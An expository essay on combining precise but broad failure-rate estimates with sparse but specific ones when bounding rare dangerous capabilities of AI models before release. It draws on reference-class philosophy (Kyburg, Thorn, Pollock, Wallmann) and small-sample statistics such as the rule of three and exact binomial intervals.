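# Combining precise narrow benchmark estimates with coarse broad estimates of rare dangerous AI capabilities

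## Rates, intervals and reference classes

Before an AI model is released, its developer and sometimes outside evaluators test it for dangerous behaviour, such as breaking into a computer network or helping a user build a weapon. A model that passes may still do harm later, because the tests include a limited number of attempts and people will use the model in ways the testers did not try. The evaluator therefore needs to estimate how probable a rare harmful event is in actual use, given that the model has passed.

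The evidence is usually of two kinds. One kind, such as results from a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) or a long record of runs by older models, is plentiful and gives a precise estimate, but for cases that differ from the ones that matter. The other kind concerns the right cases but is so sparse that the estimate spans a factor of ten or more. Philosophers of probability have argued since John Venn, in the nineteenth century, over which kind should take precedence. Statisticians and reliability engineers have developed their own methods for combining the two.

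### How often, and whether at all

The phrase "rare dangerous capability" combines two unknowns. One is the frequency of failure, meaning the share of attempts in which the harmful event happens. If a model fails in 1 attempt in 10,000, and users make 10,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000, or about 63%. More testing gives a more precise estimate of this frequency.

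The other unknown is whether the model has the capability at all. Test runs without a success are evidence about this only under an assumption about how often a capable model would succeed. Suppose an evaluator starts with a 10% probability that the model is capable, and assumes that a capable model would succeed in 1% of attempts. After 300 attempts without a success, Bayes' theorem lowers that probability to about 0.5%. If a capable model would succeed only once in 10,000 attempts, the same result lowers it only to 9.7%.

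An average score can hide where the variation in results comes from. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards institute NIST, splits this variation into differences between questions and inconsistency on the same question. NIST's summary, *New Report*, describes two tasks on which a set of language models averaged roughly 83%. On word problems about simple tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question, but results varied a good deal between questions. On a task about the validity of logical arguments, the pattern was reversed. The same distinction matters for rare harm. A failure rate of 0.1% can mean a 0.1% chance of failure on every task, or near-certain failure on one task in a thousand. In the second case, anyone who finds that task can repeat the failure at will.

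The two unknowns also require different comparison cases. An evaluator can estimate a frequency by counting runs, which are easy to repeat. Judging from past experience whether a new model has a capability at all requires counting models, and there may be only a handful of comparable ones.

### Direct inference and the choice of class

A reference class is a set of cases whose observed rate is used to judge a new case in that set. Direct inference is the step from that rate to a probability for the new case. Thorn, in *Two Problems of Direct Inference*, gives the example of a neighbour's dog, Flint. If 5% of dogs have fleas, then, absent other information, the probability that Flint has fleas is 0.05. Insurers and weather forecasters reason this way. The probability describes the state of the evidence, since Flint either has fleas or does not. Wallmann (2017), in *A Bayesian Solution to the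 Conflict of Narrowness and Precision*, says of a similar case that the probability expresses the reasoner's lack of knowledge, not randomness in the world.

But Flint is also a small dog, a dachshund and a brown dog, and fleas may be more common in some of these classes than in others. The philosopher Alan Hájek describes this as the reference class problem, in which a single event can belong to many classes and its probability can change with the class used. A run of a new AI model is also a run of some language model, a run of a model from a particular family, and a run of a model behind a particular safety filter. Each of these classes may have its own failure rate.

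*Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023), a reply to the philosopher Fuller that builds on Hájek's 2007 argument, holds that the reference class problem remains even if the probability is treated as a degree of belief. Someone who reasons in degrees of belief must still decide which objective facts should constrain them, and that decision involves choosing a reference class. According to *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, purely statistical tools can efficiently reduce the problem across many simultaneous predictions but cannot solve it for one individual. A developer deciding whether to release a particular model is closer to the individual case.

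Hans Reichenbach's classic advice, from 1949, is to use the narrowest class for which reliable figures exist. In Wallmann's example, 27.3% of male Austrians smoke, so Roland, a male Austrian, has a 0.273 probability of smoking. If we then learn that Roland is 32 and that 35.7% of male Austrians aged 32 smoke, the probability becomes 0.357, because the second class shares more of his known features.

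One difficulty with using the narrowest reference class with data is that sometimes no such class is the narrowest. Thorn imagines that 60% of small-breed dogs and 40% of boarhounds live to twelve, that dachshunds belong to both classes, and that nobody has figures for dachshunds. An evaluator who has records for the same model in another product and for an older model in the same product has the same problem, because neither class lies inside the other.

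The second difficulty is that narrower classes have fewer members, so large samples are harder to collect. The narrowest class contains only the case itself, and its rate is either 0 or 1, which doesn't help to predict the case. Venn wrote that we reject very narrow classes for "a practical rather than a theoretical reason". In Wallmann's harder version of the Roland example, the class that fits Roland better has the less precise estimate. The smoking rate for male Austrians is still 27.3%, but we know only that between 20% and 50% of the 32-year-olds smoke.

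That range is an interval estimate, a pair of limits between which the true rate plausibly lies. The narrower the interval, the more precise the estimate. Precision does not show whether the reference class is the right one, since a large sample from the wrong class also gives a narrow interval.

### Intervals for small counts

Tests for rare events often record no failures, which the standard formula for a 95% confidence interval handles badly. The formula gives r ± 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n), where r is the observed failure rate in n runs. At r = 0 the margin is zero, which would mean that even 20 runs without a failure prove failure is impossible. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, cite this as one sign that the formula is unfit for small language-model evaluations. In their main simulation, it did poorly even away from zero. With 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained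 the true value 92.5% of the time.

A better answer for zero failures needs only a line of algebra. If each run fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no failure in n runs is (1 − p)^n. Now find the p at which this chance has dropped to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Any higher failure rate would have produced a clean record less than one time in twenty. After 2,000 clean runs the bound is 0.15%, and after 3 million it is one in a million. Because bounds as low as the second require so many runs, some researchers try to forecast rare failures from small tests.

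Doctors have used the rule for decades. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications, and said it was valid for n above 30. They took it from the statistician Hanley, whose 1983 paper was titled *If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?*

When there are a few failures, the exact binomial (Clopper-Pearson) interval extends the same reasoning. If x of n runs fail, the upper end of the 95% interval is the rate at which x or fewer failures would have a probability of 2.5%, and the lower end is the rate at which x or more failures would have that probability. For 2 failures in 2,000 runs, the interval runs from 0.012% to 0.36%. At a true rate of 0.36%, an evaluator would expect about 7 failures and would see 2 or fewer only 2.5% of the time.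 At a true rate of 0.012%, the evaluator would expect about a quarter of a failure and would see 2 or more 2.5% of the time.

For zero failures, the upper limit of this two-sided interval is about 3.7/n, slightly higher than the rule of three's 3/n, because half of the 5% goes to the lower end. When only an upper bound matters, 3/n is the right figure.

Bowyer and colleagues prefer other intervals to the exact one, which they find wider than necessary. But their main simulation drew true rates evenly between 0 and 1, so hardly any were as low as one in 10,000. For someone who wants to bound a harm, the exact interval may be the better choice despite its width, because it contains the true rate at least 95% of the time whatever that rate is, so long as the runs are independent and share one failure rate.

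That last condition is easy to violate. Suppose 30,000 attempts consist of 300 prompts run 100 times each, and each prompt either always triggers the failure or never does. The repetitions add no information, so the evaluator has only 300 independent observations, and the bound on the share of prompts that trigger the failure is 1% instead of 0.01%. Real cases lie between this extreme and full independence. Bowyer and colleagues simulated grouped questions and found that, in small samples, even the usual correction for grouping did not bring the intervals' coverage up to 95%.

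The 95% means that if the test were repeated many times, 95% of the intervals the method produced would contain the true rate. Readers also tend to mistake it for the probability that the true rate lies inside this particular interval. Calculating that probability requires a prior, a distribution of belief about the rate before the test, and with zero failures the choice of prior matters. After 2,000 clean runs, a prior that treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely gives an expected failure rate of 0.05%. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice for assuming little, gives half that. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* takes such disagreements as a reason to put real knowledge into the prior.

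The same article warns that cautious upper bounds may backfire when used in further calculations. An upper bound is a poor substitute for a best guess. For example, a model with no failures in 300 runs has an upper bound of 1%, while a model with 100 failures in 20,000 runs has an upper bound of about 0.6%. An evaluator who ranks models by their bounds would choose the second model, which fails about once in 200 runs, over the first, which has no observed failures. Combining several bounds makes the problem worse because, according to *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, the pessimism compounds beyond the 5% level that the rule of three specifies.

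### Two senses of "narrow"

Philosophers call one reference class narrower than another when it lies inside the other and still contains the case in question. For example, the runs of one model are a narrower class than the runs of its whole model family. A narrower class fits the case more closely but usually has less data. This section uses the clearer word "specific", and always for a class that contains the case.

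AI researchers call a benchmark narrow when it covers a small part of what people do with the model. A slice is the part of all real uses that the benchmark covers. Automated benchmarks often supply thousands of inexpensive attempts and therefore a tight interval, but Bowyer and colleagues list expert-made benchmarks with 15 or 75 items. Even when the interval is tight, the next real use may fall outside the slice.

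The two senses of "narrow" have opposite implications. Reichenbach's advice to prefer the narrower class applies only when the case belongs to that class. If an evaluator knows that the next use will be of the kind the benchmark tests, the benchmark supplies a specific class and the evaluator can follow the advice. Otherwise, the benchmark's rate describes the model's behavior in only one part of its operational profile, the distribution of inputs that a system meets in actual use. Preferring that rate because it is "narrow" would confuse the two senses.

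Benchmark results need careful interpretation even for uses that resemble the benchmark. Keller and colleagues distinguish a model's accuracy on the fixed set of benchmark questions from its accuracy on the larger population of similar questions. The interval for the larger population is wider because it includes the uncertainty from sampling the benchmark questions. According to NIST, two models can differ significantly on the benchmark but show no significant difference on the larger population. That population still contains only questions similar to those in the benchmark, so statistical analysis of the sample cannot extend the estimate to other kinds of use.

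### Two worked examples

The following two examples are invented. Each places the precise estimate on a different side.

In example A, a developer has run one test 1,000,000 times across a family of related models and seen 200 failures, a rate of 0.02%. A new model joins the family, and the developer can run the test on it only 2,000 times. These runs produce 0, 2 or 3 failures, depending on the version of the example. In example B, an evaluator has a benchmark that covers 60% of the uses a model will meet, and the model has not failed in 30,000 attempts on it. No tests cover the other 40%, where experts judge that the failure rate is at most 2%.

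| Invented data | Observed rate | 95% interval or ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| A: model family, 200 failures in 1,000,000 runs | 0.02% | 0.017% to 0.023% |
| A: new model, 0 failures in 2,000 runs | 0% | 0% to 0.18% |
| A: new model, 2 failures in 2,000 runs | 0.1% | 0.012% to 0.36% |
| A: new model, 3 failures in 2,000 runs | 0.15% | 0.031% to 0.44% |
| B: benchmark (60% of uses), 0 failures in 30,000 attempts | 0% | at most 0.01%, by the 3/n rule |
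| B: remaining 40% of uses, no tests | none | at most 2%, by expert judgment |

In example A, the estimate is precise for the broad class (the model family) and loose for the specific class (runs of the new model). The family's interval lies inside the new model's interval after 2 failures but entirely below it after 3, so a single failure can determine whether the intervals overlap.

The family's tight interval describes the average failure rate over the family, and the rates of individual members may differ. If the family consisted of ten models with 100,000 runs each, all 200 failures could come from one model that failed in 0.2% of its runs, while the other nine never failed. The between-class spread is how much the true rates differ among the subclasses of a broad class, and it cannot be determined from a total of 200 failures in a million runs.

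In example B, the precise estimate applies only to uses the benchmark covers, and a use drawn at random has a 40% chance of falling outside them. The expert ceiling for those other uses is 200 times as high as the benchmark's bound. The ceiling is not based on a sample, so no confidence level can be calculated for it, and how far it can be trusted depends on how well the experts know those uses.

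### Four positions

The four positions differ on what an evaluator should report in such cases. Henry Kyburg and Choh Man Teng would use the most specific class that contains the case, and would prefer the broad class for its precision only when its interval lies inside the specific class's interval. Paul Thorn and John Pollock would infer the unknown rate of the specific class from the rates that subsets of the broad class typically have. Wallmann would pool the two estimates, giving the broad class less weight as the sample from the specific class grows; applied statistics has closely related methods. Proponents of the fourth position would not blend the estimates, and would report an upper bound on the failure rate, at a stated level of confidence or under stated assumptions.

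## Use the most specific class, with precision as the tie-break

Kyburg and Teng build on Reichenbach's advice to use the narrowest class with reliable figures. This matters because if a new model fails more often than the rest of its family, an evaluator who relies on the family's rate will keep predicting too few failures. Venn considered how long an Englishman called John Smith would live. Smith's native county and place of residence could both affect the answer, so in principle the class should specify both. Venn stopped adding such details only because he thought probability deals with averages over large numbers.

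Thorn writes in *On the Preference for More Specific Reference Classes* that the advice to use the most specific class is so plausible that its advocates, including Venn, made little effort to argue for it. Thorn argues that the rate in the most specific class gives the most accurate predictions for members of that class.

Reichenbach also suggested that when classes overlap, the right one to use is their intersection. Williamson (2022), in *Direct Inference and Probabilistic Accounts of Induction*, quotes Reichenbach's example of a man who is 21 and has tuberculosis, for whom the right class is 21-year-olds with tuberculosis. This requires figures for the intersection, which an evaluator with a new model in a new product usually doesn't have.

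### Why Kyburg used intervals

Reichenbach did not say how reliable the figures must be. *Computing Reference Classes* (Loui 2013), a paper from the 1980s about a program that applied Kyburg's rules, illustrates the difficulty with a baseball game in which the New York Mets will play at home, Dwight Gooden will pitch and Keith Hernandez will bat. Loui has the Mets' record in home games and in home games that Gooden pitched, but none that takes Hernandez into account. If he keeps adding details, he ends with a class that contains only this game, and nobody can know its win rate beforehand.

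Kyburg's solution was to give every class an interval, however little anyone knows about it. A class with no data gets the interval from 0 to 1, which contains every other interval. When one interval is nested inside another, Kyburg uses the more precise one, so the class of one game never overrides a class with a real record, and he doesn't need a separate threshold for "reliable".

Intervals also let us distinguish a real disagreement from a lack of data. Two point estimates almost always differ, so a rule that preferred the specific class whenever the estimates differed would choose it nearly every time, even with a sample of five. With intervals, a small sample from the specific class can be compatible with the broad class's rate. Loui also objects to the alternative, making up the missing numbers.

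Haenni, Romeijn and colleagues (2008), in *Probabilistic Logics and Probabilistic Networks*, explain that on Kyburg's view the evidence supports the interval's two limits and no particular degree of belief between them. He therefore did not treat the interval as a range from which a reasoner may pick a value.

### The three rules

Kyburg and Teng say that two intervals conflict if neither contains the other, even if they overlap. Wallmann describes what Kyburg and Teng would do in three situations.

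If one class lies inside the other and their intervals conflict, the specificity rule is to use the interval for the specific class. For example, if the interval is 0.4 to 0.6 for the broad class and 0.5 to 0.8 for the specific one, the answer is 0.5 to 0.8.

If one class lies inside the other and the specific class's interval contains the broad class's interval, the precision rule is to use the broad class. For example, if the interval is 0.3 to 0.5 for the broad class and 0.25 to 0.7 for the specific one, the answer is 0.3 to 0.5. Kyburg called this rule the principle of strength.

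If neither class lies inside the other, they take the smallest interval that covers both classes' intervals. For example, the intervals 0.3 to 0.5 and 0.4 to 0.7 combine to give 0.3 to 0.7. In the older version that Loui programmed, two such classes with conflicting intervals were both unusable, and the reasoner had to look for a third. Kyburg had changed his mind about these cases by 1991, according to *A Modification to Evidential Probability* (2013).

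The covering rule applies when an evaluator has records for the new model in another product and for an older model in the same product. If the failure rates are 0.01% to 0.05% and 0.03% to 0.2%, the rule gives a range of 0.01% to 0.2%. The new model's rate in this product could still fall outside that range, because the product may bring out a weakness in the model that appears in neither record.

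With more than two classes, the order of the steps matters. Wallmann's example has five classes, each inside the previous one. Kyburg and Teng start with the most specific class and discard every broader class whose interval conflicts with it. They repeat this with the next most specific remaining class until no conflicts are left. Then they take the narrowest interval.

| Class | Interval | Result | Result if 0.19 were 0.20 |
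|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (broadest) | 0.21 to 0.22 | out at step 2 | final answer |
| R1 and R2 | 0.2 to 0.3 | out at step 2 | stays, but wider |
| R1 to R3 | 0.4 to 0.8 | final answer | out at step 2 |
| R1 to R4 | 0.19 to 0.6 | out at step 1 | stays, but wider |
| R1 to R5 (most specific) | 0.2 to 0.8 | stays, but wider | stays, but wider |

Step 1 eliminates the interval 0.19 to 0.6 because it starts just below 0.2 and so conflicts with 0.2 to 0.8. In step 2, the interval 0.4 to 0.8 eliminates 0.2 to 0.3 and 0.21 to 0.22. That leaves 0.2 to 0.8 and 0.4 to 0.8, and the answer is 0.4 to 0.8 because it is narrower.

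In the last column, only the lower end of one interval changes, from 0.19 to 0.20. That interval now survives step 1, and in step 2 it eliminates 0.4 to 0.8. The answer becomes 0.21 to 0.22, which doesn't overlap with the original answer.

### Why let the broad class win?

The specificity rule is close to common practice, but the precision rule is harder to accept, since it has us ignore something we know about the case. Kyburg (2013), in *Semantics for Probabilistic Inference*, a paper from the early 1990s, admits that the precision rule is controversial and defends it with an insurance example. Kyburg thinks an insurer who learns that an applicant is a Mormon may keep using the death rate of the broader population unless it knows that the rate among Mormons is different. A vague estimate for Mormons that is compatible with the general rate doesn't count as knowing that.

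According to Kyburg, the insurer concludes only that the evidence about this applicant supports a probability within the general population's interval, since the vague figure for Mormons added nothing to what it already knew. It doesn't conclude that the death rate among Mormons lies within that interval.

The rule has some independent support. *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* describes the random-worlds method, which gives equal weight to every possible world compatible with what we know and uses the share of those worlds in which a statement is true as the degree of belief in it. When each class lies inside the next, this method agrees with Kyburg's rule without assuming it. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because when all worlds have equal weight, a large subclass has nearly the same rate as the class around it in most of them. An evaluator who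 is unsure whether a new model resembles its family cannot assume that similarity.

Kyburg puts the burden of proof on the person who claims that the specific class is different. This suits an insurer with many policies, because charging some applicants too much and others too little roughly balances out. It suits rare harms less well, because underestimating the rate is usually much worse than overestimating it, and a small test is unlikely to show a difference even if there is one.

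### The rules applied to the new model

In example A, the new model's interval after two failures (0.012% to 0.36%) contains the family's interval (0.017% to 0.023%), so the precision rule selects the family's interval. The result is the same after one failure or none.

After three failures the intervals conflict, so under the specificity rule the evaluator uses the new model's whole interval, 0.031% to 0.44%. The third failure raised the upper end about 19-fold, from 0.023% to 0.44%. Before that failure, the evaluator expected about 2 failures in 10,000 uses, and now expects between 3 and 44.

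The third failure is informative. If the new model failed at the family's rate of 0.02%, it would have less than a 1% chance of failing three or more times in 2,000 runs. But two or more failures would also be unusual at that rate, with a chance of about 6%. The answer stays fixed and then jumps, even though the evidence changes gradually.

The precision rule also often misses a model that is much worse than its family. A model that fails in 0.1% of runs, five times the family's rate, will produce two or fewer failures in 2,000 runs about 68% of the time, and the evaluator will then report about 0.02%. A model that fails at ten times the family's rate will still be missed this way about 24% of the time.

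### Instability and Stone's bet

Wallmann's first objection is that a small change in the broad class's rate can make the answer jump. In his simplest example, the specific class has the interval 0.2 to 0.6 and the broad class has a rate of exactly 0.2, so the precision rule gives 0.2. If the broad rate is 0.19 instead, it conflicts with the specific interval, and the rule gives 0.2 to 0.6.

In the five-class example, moving one limit by 0.01 replaced a wide interval with a very narrow and much lower one. That jump goes in the less cautious direction, so I don't think it is enough to defend the rule by saying that any rule with a threshold jumps somewhere and that the jump in example A is cautious.

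Wallmann also objects that the rules treat all values in an interval alike, even when the evidence favors some over others. When an interval comes from a sample, values near the observed rate usually fit the sample better than values near the ends. After two failures in 2,000 runs, the data are about five times as probable if the new model's rate is 0.1% as if it is 0.02%. The precision rule still gives the family's rate of 0.02%, because that value is inside the interval.

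Wallmann takes a bet from the philosopher Mark Stone, whose article *Kyburg, Levi, and Petersen* concerns a long dispute over how Kyburg and Isaac Levi choose reference classes. The Ace Urn Company orders balls for its urns, and 51% of them are red. For its Taiwan Division, we know only that the proportion is somewhere between 1% and 52%. Someone draws a ball from an urn made in Taiwan, and a brilliant chef offers us a meal if we guess its colour. (We may instead take the meal if a die comes up 6, but that is a worse chance than a sensible guess.)

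The figure 0.51 lies inside the interval from 0.01 to 0.52, so the precision rule gives 0.51 and we should guess red. Stone and Wallmann would guess black. Only a small part of the Taiwan interval lies above 0.5, and if all its values were equally likely, the probability of black would be about 0.73.

Stone's example doesn't mention a sample, so the argument about values near the observed rate does not apply directly. The better guess depends on how much the divisions differ from one another. If they all order almost exactly the company's proportion, 51% is a good guess for Taiwan too, and red is right. But if the divisions' proportions follow a bell curve around 51%, cut off at 52% for Taiwan, red is the better guess only when the curve's standard deviation is below about two percentage points. Kyburg and Teng's rule doesn't use the spread, so its answer is red however large the spread is.

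### Kyburg against Bayes

A Bayesian would avoid the jumps by starting with a prior and updating it gradually. Kyburg resisted this because he thought Bayesian principles contradict direct inference. In *The Basic Bayesian Blunder*, he concludes that we should keep direct inference and use Bayesian methods only where they fit within it.

Williamson gives a short proof of a contradiction of this kind. Suppose 17% of 21-year-olds develop a cough within a year, and 97% of 21-year-olds with tuberculosis do. Cheesewright is 21. If we don't know whether he has tuberculosis, the narrowest class with figures gives 0.17. If we learn that he has it, the probability is 0.97. If we learn that he doesn't, we have no figures for 21-year-olds without tuberculosis, so we fall back on all 21-year-olds and again get 0.17. But if s is the probability that he has tuberculosis, the probability calculus requires

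0.17 = 0.97 × s + 0.17 × (1 − s)

and this holds only if s = 0. We would have to be certain that Cheesewright doesn't have tuberculosis before anyone had examined him.

The second 0.17 is doubtful. Since people with tuberculosis cough more, people without it must cough less than average. Given the two known figures, their rate lies between 0 and 17%, and it can be close to 17% only if hardly anyone has tuberculosis. Kyburg's precision rule would still give 0.17, because 0.17 lies at the very edge of that interval. In Stone's urn, too, the broad class's figure is close to one end of the specific class's interval.

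Williamson also keeps direct inference, but he gives up the standard Bayesian assumption that a single prior fixes all conditional degrees of belief. Similarly, an evaluator who follows Kyburg's rules cannot simply put the resulting intervals into Bayes' theorem as if they all came from one prior.

Kyburg did allow Bayesian reasoning when the prior itself comes from known frequencies. Haenni and colleagues call this the principle of richness, and it comes before specificity and precision. The principle could matter in example A if the developer had separate failure rates for many earlier models in the family, because those rates would show how often a new model is much worse than average. Without them, the evaluator has to rely on the precision rule in the situation where it is least trustworthy.

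### Simulations with coin bets

One way to compare Kyburg's approach with the Bayesian one is to have simulated players make decisions with each. In an earlier study, Peden and Radzvilas simulated a coin game with Bayesian, frequentist and Williamsonian players, plus one who extrapolated from past tosses. Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis (2023) used a similar game to test Kyburg's system in *Making decisions with evidential probability and objective Bayesian calibration inductive logics*.

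In each game, a player watched four tosses of a biased coin and could then bet on a fifth at a random price or abstain. A test consisted of 1,000 games with the same coin, and the players remembered its tosses from earlier games. Each coin's chance of landing heads was 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. The Bayesian player began with a flat prior. The Kyburgian players calculated exact binomial intervals at the 50%, 95% or 99% level, and each used a different rule for turning an interval into a bet.

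The three best Kyburgian players did as well as the Bayesian when they used 50% intervals. At 95% and 99%, the Bayesian had a small but statistically significant advantage, except when the coin was fair. Players who maximised their worst-case expected payoff did poorly because they abstained too often in the early games, when their intervals were wide. Radzvilas and colleagues attribute the success of the 50% intervals to the value of learning quickly, since even a few tosses give some information about the coin and players who miss a good bet forgo its expected payoff.

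This is decent evidence that a decision-maker can work with Kyburg's intervals without losing much. It is no evidence for the precision rule, because Radzvilas and colleagues set aside the choice between reference classes, and each coin supplied only one relevant class. Their coins also had no rare outcomes, and a bad bet could lose no more than the stake, so the results provide little evidence about a harm that happens once in 10,000 runs.

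In example A, the confidence level also affects when the evaluator switches from the family's interval to the new model's. If the evaluator uses the same level for both classes, the switch happens at 2 failures with 50% intervals, at 3 with 95% and at 4 with 99.9%. Kyburg thought that the level should depend partly on what is at stake.

As a result, a cautious evaluator who demands more confidence can perversely get a narrower answer. After three failures, the answer at the 95% level is 0.031% to 0.44%. If the evaluator decides that the stakes require 99.9% instead, the new model's interval widens to about 0.007% to 0.7%, which contains the family's 99.9% interval of about 0.016% to 0.025%. The precision rule then applies again and selects the family's interval, whose upper limit is about 18 times lower than that of the 95% answer.

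### Why the benchmark figure does not win in example B

In Example B, the benchmark's range (0 to 0.01%) lies inside the experts' range for the untested uses (0 to 2%), so the precision rule can seem to apply too.

But the precision rule compares classes that are both known to contain the case, and here the evaluator doesn't know whether the next use is of the kind the benchmark tests. In Haenni and colleagues' formal version, a class can supply a probability for a case only if the reasoner's accepted evidence includes the statement that the case belongs to that class. Kyburg's own statement of the rule has the same premise. *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* gives the example of a magpie called Tweety. If we have figures for moody magpies but don't know whether Tweety is moody, under reference-class theories we typically ignore those figures.

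If the evaluator doesn't know what kind of use comes next, the only class certain to contain it is the class of all uses. The benchmark result helps estimate the rate for 60% of those uses, but it cannot be used as the rate for all of them.

It is less clear whether Kyburg's rules let the evaluator use the experts' 2% ceiling. Haenni and colleagues describe a system in which a statement counts as evidence only if statements of its kind are wrong rarely enough, and nobody may have checked how often these experts are wrong. Without the ceiling, the failure rate in the untested 40% could be anything from 0 to 1. Loui, however, would let an expert's opinion supply a frequency where there are no records. The evaluator could then use the 2%, but would have to defend it separately, because neither the benchmark nor Kyburg's rules can show that the experts are right.

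## Infer the specific class's rate from the broad class

Under Kyburg and Teng's precision rule, the broad class's figure can replace a vague figure for the specific class. Thorn always reasons from the specific class and uses the broad class only to estimate the specific class's unknown rate. In example A, an evaluator who follows Thorn would estimate the new model's failure rate, given that its family fails in 0.02% of runs.

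### Why accuracy favours the specific class

In *On the Preference for More Specific Reference Classes*, Thorn considers a reasoner who must give every member of a class the same probability because the reasoner knows nothing that distinguishes them. This excludes an oracle that gives probability 1 to every run that will fail and 0 to the rest.

To compare the remaining policies, Thorn needs a measure of accuracy. A scoring rule assigns a score to a stated probability once the outcome is known. The rule is proper if people can never expect a better score by stating a probability other than the one they hold. Let S(r, 1) be the score for stating r when the event happens, and S(r, 0) the score when it doesn't. The rule is proper if, for all r and s,

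s × S(s, 1) + (1 − s) × S(s, 0) ≥ s × S(r, 1) + (1 − s) × S(r, 0)

It is strictly proper if the left side is larger whenever r and s differ.

Squared error is the best-known example. The penalty for stating v is (1 − v)² if the event happens and v² if it doesn't. If a share f of the class fails and every member gets the probability v, the average penalty is

f(1 − v)² + (1 − f)v² = (v − f)² + f(1 − f)

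The last term doesn't depend on v, so the penalty is smallest when v = f, the true rate in the class. The same result holds for other proper rules. Since a share f of the members fail, the average score over the class is the sum in the definition with s = f, and no stated probability scores better than f.

Suppose two models run equally often and fail in 1% and 3% of runs. An evaluator who uses their combined rate of 2% for both adds 0.01², or 0.0001, to the average squared-error penalty. The increase can be even smaller when failures are rare. Using 0.02% for a model that fails in 0.1% of runs adds less than a millionth, although the model will fail five times as often as forecast. The theorem gives a reason to want the right rate, but squared error is a poor measure of the harm from using a wrong one.

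Thorn concedes that the theorem may not persuade someone who prefers linear scoring, where the penalty is the distance between the stated probability v and the outcome. The average penalty is then f(1 − v) + (1 − f)v, which is smallest at v = 0 whenever f is below one half. An evaluator scored this way would do best by assigning every rare failure a probability of zero, so linear scoring has little appeal here.

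Two other limits matter more. The theorem concerns judgments about all members of a class, or about a member drawn at random, and it requires an exact rate for every class. Wallmann points out that a reasoner may care about one decision instead of average accuracy. Pollock answered that all cases are single cases, and that people who reason this way will tend to get them right. His answer, like Kyburg's defence of the precision rule, suits an insurer better than a developer deciding on one release. According to Wallmann, Williamson aims to limit the worst-case loss. Given a best estimate of 0.25 and an interval from 0.1 to 0.4, he would use 0.4, the value closest to one half. For a rare failure, that would mean using the interval's upper limit.

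### Counting subsets

When the exact rate is unknown, Thorn uses the expected rate, which is the average of the possible rates weighted by their probabilities. He shows that this gives the best expected accuracy, but acknowledges that this result supports using the expected rate only if those probabilities are right.

He gets them by counting. In his example, Company B has 100 soldiers, of whom 25 are NCOs (non-commissioned officers, such as sergeants). Bill belongs to the company's ten-member command unit. Either 20% or 30% of the unit are NCOs, depending on whether the company is artillery or infantry, and we don't know which.

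Thorn treats the command unit as one of the many sets of ten that could be formed from the company's soldiers. If C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n, there are C(25, 2) × C(75, 8) sets with two NCOs and C(25, 3) × C(75, 7) sets with three. These numbers are in the ratio 51 to 46, so the rates 0.2 and 0.3 get probabilities of 51/97 and 46/97. The expected rate is

0.2 × 0.526 + 0.3 × 0.474 ≈ 0.247

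and this is also the probability that Bill is an NCO. Thorn prints 0.515 and 0.485 for the weights and 0.2485 for the answer, but his own formula gives the figures above. The slip doesn't affect his argument. The size of the company hardly matters either, since the formula gives 0.25 for a company of 20 and about 0.247 for one of several million.

If we knew nothing about the command unit, every rate from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 would be possible. About 4.8% of the sets of ten contain no NCOs, 18.1% contain one, and so on. The weighted average of the eleven rates is exactly 0.25, the rate for the whole company. The expected rate for the class that contains only Bill is also 0.25, so Thorn can prefer the most specific class without getting a useless answer.

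The method still needs to restrict what counts as a class. Someone could put Bill in a class with the company's 25 NCOs and conclude that he is almost certainly an NCO, because at least 25 of the 26 members are. An evaluator could likewise group the next run with the family's 200 failures. Thorn excludes such gerrymandered classes and cites an earlier article of his for formal criteria.

### Pollock and random worlds

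Pollock imagined someone choosing a subset of a much larger set, one with 10,000,000 objects, and asking us to guess the subset's size. It could be any size, but 99% of the subsets have within 0.08% of 5,000,000 members, as he notes in the passage that Wallmann quotes. Pollock extended such counts to infinite sets, where almost every subset has practically the same rate as the whole. He called this rate the expectable value and used it as the probability for the individual case. An expectable value exists only if the spread among subsets shrinks to zero as the broad class grows, so the approach does not allow for subclasses whose rates differ.

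The random-worlds method of Bacchus, Grove, Halpern and Koller counts possible worlds instead of subsets. In *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief*, they suppose that between 70% and 80% of birds chirp, that between 0% and 99% of magpies do, and that Tweety is a magpie. Their method gives a probability between 0.7 and 0.8 that Tweety chirps, the same range the precision rule gives.

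Unlike Kyburg's method, this one gives a single number, and other information can affect where in the interval that number falls. It can also use figures for a class that may not contain the case. If 90% of birds chirp but only 20% of moody magpies do, and we don't know Tweety's mood, the method gives a probability below 0.9, whereas Kyburg's rules would leave it at 0.9. Using such figures would help in example B, where the next use may or may not resemble the benchmark.

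Thorn's, Pollock's and the random-worlds approaches all weight every arrangement of the members equally, so their similar answers are not independent support.

### Wallmann's counterexamples

Wallmann keeps Company B as it is and changes only the higher of the two possible rates for the command unit.

| Possible rates for the unit | Weight on the higher rate | Probability that Bill is an NCO |
|---|---|---|
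| 0.2 or 0.3 | 0.474 | 0.247 |
| 0.2 or 0.4 | 0.335 | 0.267 |
| 0.2 or 0.5 | 0.153 | 0.246 |
| 0.2 or 0.6 | 0.041 | 0.216 |
| 0.2 or 0.7 | 0.006 | 0.203 |

(Wallmann gives 0.266 in the second row, the same figure rounded down.) From the second row on, the answer falls as the higher rate rises. Rates far above 0.25 are so uncommon among sets of ten soldiers that their lower weight more than offsets the increase in the rate.

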